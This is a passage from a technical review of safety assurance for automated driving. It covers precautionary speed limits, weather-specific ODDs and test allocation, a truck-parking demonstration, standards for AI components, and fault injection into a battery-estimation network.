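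Developers also need to know how a perception error affects the whole car. In a simulator, they can repeat the same scene with and without the error and see whether the car still stops in time. In *A Simulation-Aided Approach to Safety Analysis of Learning-Enabled Components*, Su, Warg and Chen (2023) used simulation in the safety analysis of ADS components that learn their behaviour from data. *Enhancing Safety Assurance for Automated Driving Systems* (Su, Kang and colleagues, 2023), a related paper that Warg did not co-write, combined simulated operation with data analysis. The aim was for the vehicle to be able to reach a minimal risk condition despite unexpected disturbances.

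### Slowing down before anything happens

A car can also allow for poor perception by driving cautiously, without waiting for an alarm. The SALIENCE4CAV project lists methods for this precautionary driving among its results. Researchers from two of the project's partners, Zenseact and KTH, have published much of the work without Warg. In *Uncertainty Aware Data Driven Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems*, Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and colleagues (2022) combine statistical models of how often a dangerous event occurs and how often perception fails to derive the highest speed at which the safety claim still holds.

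In an invented example, a pedestrian steps into the car's path once every 1,000 hours, and the limit on collisions with pedestrians is 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The car reacts in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s², so it needs about 33 metres to stop from 70 km/h, 19 metres from 50 km/h and 9 metres from 30 km/h.

| Conditions | Speed | Chance of detecting the pedestrian too late to stop | Collisions per hour | Within the limit? |
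|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 70 km/h | 1 in 1,000 | 10 × 10⁻⁷ | No |
| Clear | 50 km/h | 1 in 10,000 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | Yes |
| Low sun | 50 km/h | 1 in 100 | 100 × 10⁻⁷ | No |
| Low sun | 30 km/h | 1 in 5,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | Yes |

The developer does not know these chances exactly, so Gyllenhammar and colleagues use statistical confidence limits instead of best estimates. To drive at 50 km/h in the example, the car must detect no more than one pedestrian in 2,000 too late. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 6,000 encounters without a late detection. A new car would therefore be limited to lower speeds at first and allowed to drive faster as the fleet collects data.

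In 2026, Gyllenhammar and colleagues extended the approach to other driving decisions and listed the QRN among the article's keywords. In their simulation of the jaywalking pedestrian, with another vehicle close behind the car, setting limits for more than one level of injury improved safety.

A simple calculation suggests why precaution helps both the pedestrian and the driver behind. If the pedestrian steps out 40 metres ahead and the car again needs half a second to react, it must brake at 6.2 m/s² from 70 km/h but at 2.9 m/s² from 50 km/h. At the lower speed, the following driver has much more time to respond.

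Precautionary driving doesn't require the car to recognise a kicksled as unfamiliar, as long as the failure statistics include people on kicksleds. Those statistics are hard to collect, because a car can log a late detection only if it eventually detects the person. If the network classifies a man on a kicksled as "road" and he gets out of the way, the log contains no failure unless another sensor detects him or somebody watches the video.

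## 2023 to 2026: from operating conditions to test cases and independent assessment

Snow can degrade a vehicle's sensors before a neural network receives any data. The ROADVIEW project, which had 15 partners, worked on this problem from 2022 to 2026. RISE contributed expertise in safety, explainable AI, data quality and sensors, and lists Warg among its participants.

### Weather that engineers can measure

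The ROADVIEW partners defined ODDs for five use cases, focusing on rain, fog and snow, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, an EU summary of the project. They started from ISO 34503, a standard vocabulary for describing an ODD, and added conditions that matter for cameras, thermal cameras, lidar and radar.

Rain, fog and snow affect each sensor differently. Drops on a lens blur the camera image, and heavy rain of 45 millimetres per hour shortens the distance at which a lidar recognises objects by about 30%, according to the review *Multimodal Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles*. Fog shortens lidar range by roughly a quarter, and when visibility drops to 50 metres, the lidar may return no points from beyond 20 metres. Rain and fog affect radar much less. Snowflakes reflect laser light and can look like objects. Snow also covers lane markings and blocks sensor windows,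 according to another review, *From Modality Performance to Graceful Degradation*. That review calls the statement that a sensor "works in rain" incomplete without details such as intensity, droplet size and wind.

ROADVIEW therefore produced weather it could measure. According to *REHEARSE-3D*, sprinklers on an outdoor track made rain of 10 millimetres per hour over up to 112 metres, but 25 millimetres per hour over only 56 metres. A weather hall in Germany can produce rain of 120 millimetres per hour and fog that cuts visibility to about seven metres, CCAM's *ROADVIEW Advances Automated Driving in Rain, Fog and Snow* (2026) reports. Snow is harder to specify. *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision* finds that ODD descriptions of solid precipitation still need work, so two test teams could both record "moderate snow" and mean different things.

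Warg is first author, with nine colleagues, of the project's 2024 methods paper, *From operational design domain to test cases*. CORDIS's *Robust Automated Driving in Extreme Weather* lists it beside reports on the same steps. The project first extended the ODD vocabulary, then used it to write use cases with several scenarios each. A test plan covered single components and whole vehicles, in simulation and in reality. Other reports described models that add weather noise to simulated sensor data, and ways to compare simulated tests with measurements from a proving ground. This comparison is needed because a detector that works in simulated snow may fail in real snow.

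Filtering rain, fog and snow out of lidar data improved object detection modestly, by up to 2% according to CCAM. ROADVIEW also developed a system that estimates visibility and road grip and adjusts the vehicle's speed, much like the precautionary driving that came out of SALIENCE4CAV.

### An ODD that software can check

In a hypothetical case, a driverless truck is reversing towards a loading dock at a terminal in wet snow when a worker crosses behind it. Before testing this scenario, the developer has to decide whether the truck may operate in snow.

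ODD descriptions are usually in ordinary language, which test software cannot process reliably. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, proposed writing them in Pkl, a language that Apple developed for configuration files. They turned the ISO 34503 vocabulary into a template that covers scenery, environmental conditions and moving elements such as traffic. The developer fills in a copy for each system. Some entries have default values, but the developer must fill in those that don't, such as the side of the road on which vehicles drive.

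The template also limits the values that can be entered. In the paper's example, the speed limit cannot exceed 30, so the software rejects the file if someone types 150 instead of 15. The software can export a valid file to test tools or draw it as a tree, which is easier for an independent assessor to review.

A restrictive ODD of this kind includes only the conditions that the developer has listed. If nobody at the terminal thinks of snow, the truck is not allowed to drive in it. A permissive definition includes everything the developer has not excluded, so the truck could drive in snow that nobody had considered. The restrictive definition is safer, provided that the truck can detect when it is snowing.

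The industry body ASAM (2025) has since released version 1.0.0 of OpenODD, which also specifies formats for exchanging ODDs. Skoglund, Warg and their co-authors plan to investigate whether their approach is compatible with it.

### Simulator, test track or terminal

If the terminal truck's ODD includes snow, the developer needs to choose where to test the worker's crossing. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Methodology for Test Case Allocation based on a Formalized ODD*, extended the template with four attributes:

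- hazard mitigation, or how well the test environment protects the people involved
- test complexity, or how many elements and conditions it can combine
- environment fidelity, or how closely it reproduces real conditions
- system fidelity, or how closely the system in the test matches the production version

Engineers rate each attribute from 1 (low) to 3 (high), both for the level the test case requires and for the level each test environment offers. Software then compares the test case's file with each environment's file, entry by entry. An environment is suitable if it offers at least the required level of every attribute and covers the required ODD conditions. The method leaves out cost and scheduling. The ratings for the worker in the snow might look like this:

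| | Hazard mitigation | Complexity | Environment fidelity | System fidelity | Suitable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required for the test | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | |
| Simulator | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | No |
| Real sensor hardware with simulated surroundings | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | No |
| Snowy test track with a dummy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Terminal in normal operation | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | No |

The simulator doesn't reproduce wet snow on a lens well enough. Testing at the terminal would be the most realistic, but a real worker would be walking behind a truck whose detector might not work. The developer would therefore use the test track, and could still use the simulator to vary things that depend less on snow, such as how fast the worker walks.

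Skoglund and colleagues tried the method on an example with low sun, in which a camera on the terminal building watches the area behind a reversing truck. They judged that CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, could not reproduce glare reliably. They therefore wrote a rule that lowers CARLA's system fidelity from 2 to 1 when the sun is at most 10 degrees above the horizon and within 10 degrees of a certain compass direction. The software rejected CARLA for the test and accepted a setup with a scale-model truck.

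The engineers had to know about the glare problem to write this rule. If nobody had thought of it, the simulator would have kept its rating of 2 in low sun. An assessor can use the software to check that an allocation follows from the ratings, but has to judge the ratings separately. The authors call their three-level scale preliminary.

The comparison of numbers also mishandles low temperatures. The software accepts a required number if it is equal to or below the one the environment offers. If a test needs −5 °C and the track's file gives its maximum temperature of 30 °C, the check succeeds even if the track never gets that cold. The authors acknowledge that they have not yet solved this problem for quantities with two extremes, such as temperature.

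### A truck that parks itself

Skoglund, Thorsén and colleagues (2025) tried out a reduced version of the SUNRISE framework in *Demonstrating a Scenario-Based Safety Assurance Framework in Practice*. Warg, the last of the five authors, helped review and edit the paper. In their use case, a driver leaves a truck and semi-trailer in a staging area, and the truck reverses to the dock by itself at 3 km/h.

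The framework starts from the required behaviour, the ODD and criteria for when testing is complete. Developers then retrieve scenarios from a database, allocate them to test environments, run them and use the results in a safety case. No database was available, so the team built its scenario from recorded manoeuvres of a full-size Volvo truck and the advice of an experienced driver. The test results come from CARLA and a 1:14 scale model, not the full-size truck.

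The team selected two safety goals from a hazard analysis: the vehicle must not collide, and it must not operate unless the required conditions are met. The team then derived three performance indicators from these goals.

| Indicator | Simulated runs | Runs with the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docking precision from one starting position | 50 | 10 | Paths close together in both |
| Staying inside a safety zone from varied starting positions | 200 | 17 | Mostly stable, with occasional infractions |
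| Object detection under varied ODD conditions | 0 | 0 | Not tested; the team only considered which environments would be suitable |

The paper describes the docking as highly precise, but in simulation the trailer's lengthwise error averaged 0.27 metres and reached 0.48 metres. The paper's sketch of user needs, based on discussions with truck drivers, appears to allow deviations of at most 0.2 metres at the dock.

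The scale model's sideways stopping positions varied by 4.3 centimetres, which corresponds to 60 centimetres on a full-size truck, compared with 3 centimetres in simulation. The model gives little indication of how precisely a real truck would dock, because satellite positioning errors do not shrink with the truck and the team had to place the trailer by hand.

The paper gives neither a count of safety-zone infractions nor a limit on them, because the team was more interested in the method than in a threshold. Even 200 runs without an infraction would show with 95% confidence only that the truck leaves the zone in fewer than 1.5% of manoeuvres. The safety goals have no maximum frequency either, so nobody could enter these results in a risk budget like the QRN.

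The real and simulated tests took place in clear, sunny daylight, so they did not cover the worker in the snow. The authors note that their ODD was very restricted, that the parking function is not ready for use in a product, and that good indicators and complete scenario collections would be much harder to achieve on public roads. A full safety case would also have to cover cybersecurity and foreseeable misuse. The SUNRISE framework does not include monitoring vehicles in service, which the authors consider vital.

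### Conditions that nobody listed

Under the framework, developers can test a selection of scenarios rather than all of them, but they must argue that no remaining gap could cause unreasonable risk. An ODD file helps with known conditions because software can show which entries have tests. The file is much weaker evidence about triggering conditions that nobody has identified, since a condition without an entry can't show up as a gap.

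No existing vocabulary for describing an ODD guarantees completeness, according to guidance from the University of York, so developers have to judge each description case by case. The guidance suggests starting with coarse categories and refining each one to see whether finer distinctions affect the vehicle. At the terminal, the developer could split "snow" into dry and wet snow. If the detector misses more people in wet snow, the distinction belongs in the ODD and both kinds need tests.

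Even with a complete vocabulary, a test suite could miss combinations of conditions. The template for test allocation has about 300 configurable elements, which form 44,850 pairs and almost 4.5 million groups of three. A test suite could include every element without ever combining wet snow, low sun and a worker in white clothing.

Field data can give a rough idea of how much is still unknown. Under the Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next manoeuvre reveals a new kind of problem is about the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of manoeuvres. If five kinds have each occurred only once in 10,000 manoeuvres, the chance is about 1 in 2,000. But the estimate includes only problems that somebody noticed, and summer data would be of little use for the first snowfall. The continuously updated scenario database that SUNRISE envisages could supply more varied data, although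 it was not available for the parking demonstration.

### Three standards and a battery

An independent assessor also has to know which standard applies to which part of a vehicle. In *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) explain how ISO/PAS 8800, the document on AI in road vehicles, fits with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. ISO 26262 applies to the whole function and its conventional parts, including ordinary software that prepares data for an AI model. ISO/PAS 8800 applies to the AI system and the trained model inside it. ISO 21448 also applies if the function relies on complex sensors such as cameras, lidar or radar.

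The terminal truck would need all three standards. ISO 26262 covers a frozen camera image, ISO/PAS 8800 covers a training set without snow, and ISO 21448 covers a camera that cannot see through snow. The areas overlap, because a network trained without images of snow also has a performance limitation. If the AI system cannot meet its requirements, the developer has to change the vehicle's design, for example by adding another type of sensor or excluding snow from the ODD.

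Skoglund and colleagues chose a simpler case, a neural network that estimates how much charge is left in an electric car's battery. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can overheat and, in extreme cases, go into thermal runaway. They propose placing a simple monitor without AI beside the network. The monitor uses voltage and temperature to block dangerous outputs, and engineers can develop it to a high integrity level with established methods. It has to cover every way the network can fail; otherwise, some safety requirements still apply to the network.

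The authors identify three concerns that remain specific to the AI part:

- detecting faults during operation, such as an estimate that is stuck or oscillates
- using test patterns to compare the network's estimates with expected values and find stuck signals or constant offsets
- recognising sensor inputs that are out of range and responding safely

To investigate the second concern, they injected faults into the input data of a network that other researchers had trained. The network receives voltage, current and temperature as 64-bit numbers scaled to between 0 and 1. In each run, the team fixed one bit of one input at 0 or 1 for a whole discharge cycle. Three inputs, 62 bit positions and two fixed values give 372 possible faults.

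Voltage faults caused the largest errors, followed by current and temperature. The bit's position also mattered a great deal. For example, if the eleventh bit of 0.4 sticks at 1, the number becomes 1.6. For voltage, this fault affected the estimates mainly when the charge was below about 44%, because the same bit is already 1 at higher voltages. Faults that fixed a bit at 0 distorted the temperature data most but affected the estimates least, so the size of an input error is a poor predictor of its effect.

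A range check would catch the value of 1.6. But if the third bit sticks at 0, a reading of 0.4 becomes practically zero, which is still within the range. The developer would need another check, such as one that compares the reading with earlier values.

The experiment shows that such faults matter, but the authors left testing the monitor for future work. The data also came only from discharging, whereas overcharging happens when the car is plugged in. The authors believe the results are still illustrative for charging.

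They left out ISO 21448 because the battery function has no complex sensors, so the case provides no evidence about perception. The monitor would also be hard to apply to perception, because engineers can set a voltage limit but have no comparable limit that reveals when a camera has overlooked a worker. At the terminal, a simple monitor could stop the truck whenever the lidar detects something behind it, but snowflakes could then trigger repeated stops.

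### Perception components rated QM

In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm argue that AI perception components rated QM under ISO 26262 can still need further safety analysis. Some developers assume that a QM rating makes such analysis unnecessary. The paper's example is a driver assistance system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable motorways. If the AI wrongly classifies a road as suitable, drivers may let go when they should be steering.

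In their hazard analysis, they rated the resulting safety goal QM because the driver remains responsible. In their SOTIF analysis of the same function, they rated severity S2 and controllability C2, meaning that people could be severely injured but drivers can normally avert the harm. Under ISO 26262, this combination is QM only if exposure is low, and ASIL A or B if exposure is higher. ISO 21448 still requires the developer to assess the residual risk, because a low exposure rating does not show that the risk is acceptable.

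The example shows that the two analyses can lead to different conclusions, but it doesn't show how large the risk is. Abbaspour and colleagues assume that the risk exceeds the acceptance criterion, then add a requirement that the system use different types of sensing to confirm that the car is within its ODD.

Their argument is compatible with Warg and his co-authors' work. The QRN paper had already allowed several sensors that would be rated QM under ISO 26262 to meet a strict requirement together, and the battery paper calls for applying ISO 21448 whenever a function has complex sensors. A QM rating concerns only malfunctions, so it does not mean that missing a pedestrian would be harmless.

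Rabe (2026) identifies a different gap, which is that ISO 21448 lacks explicit support for managing datasets and for other needs of machine learning. At the terminal, a SOTIF analysis might identify wet snow as a triggering condition, but the developer would still have to make sure the training and test data contain enough examples of people in wet snow.
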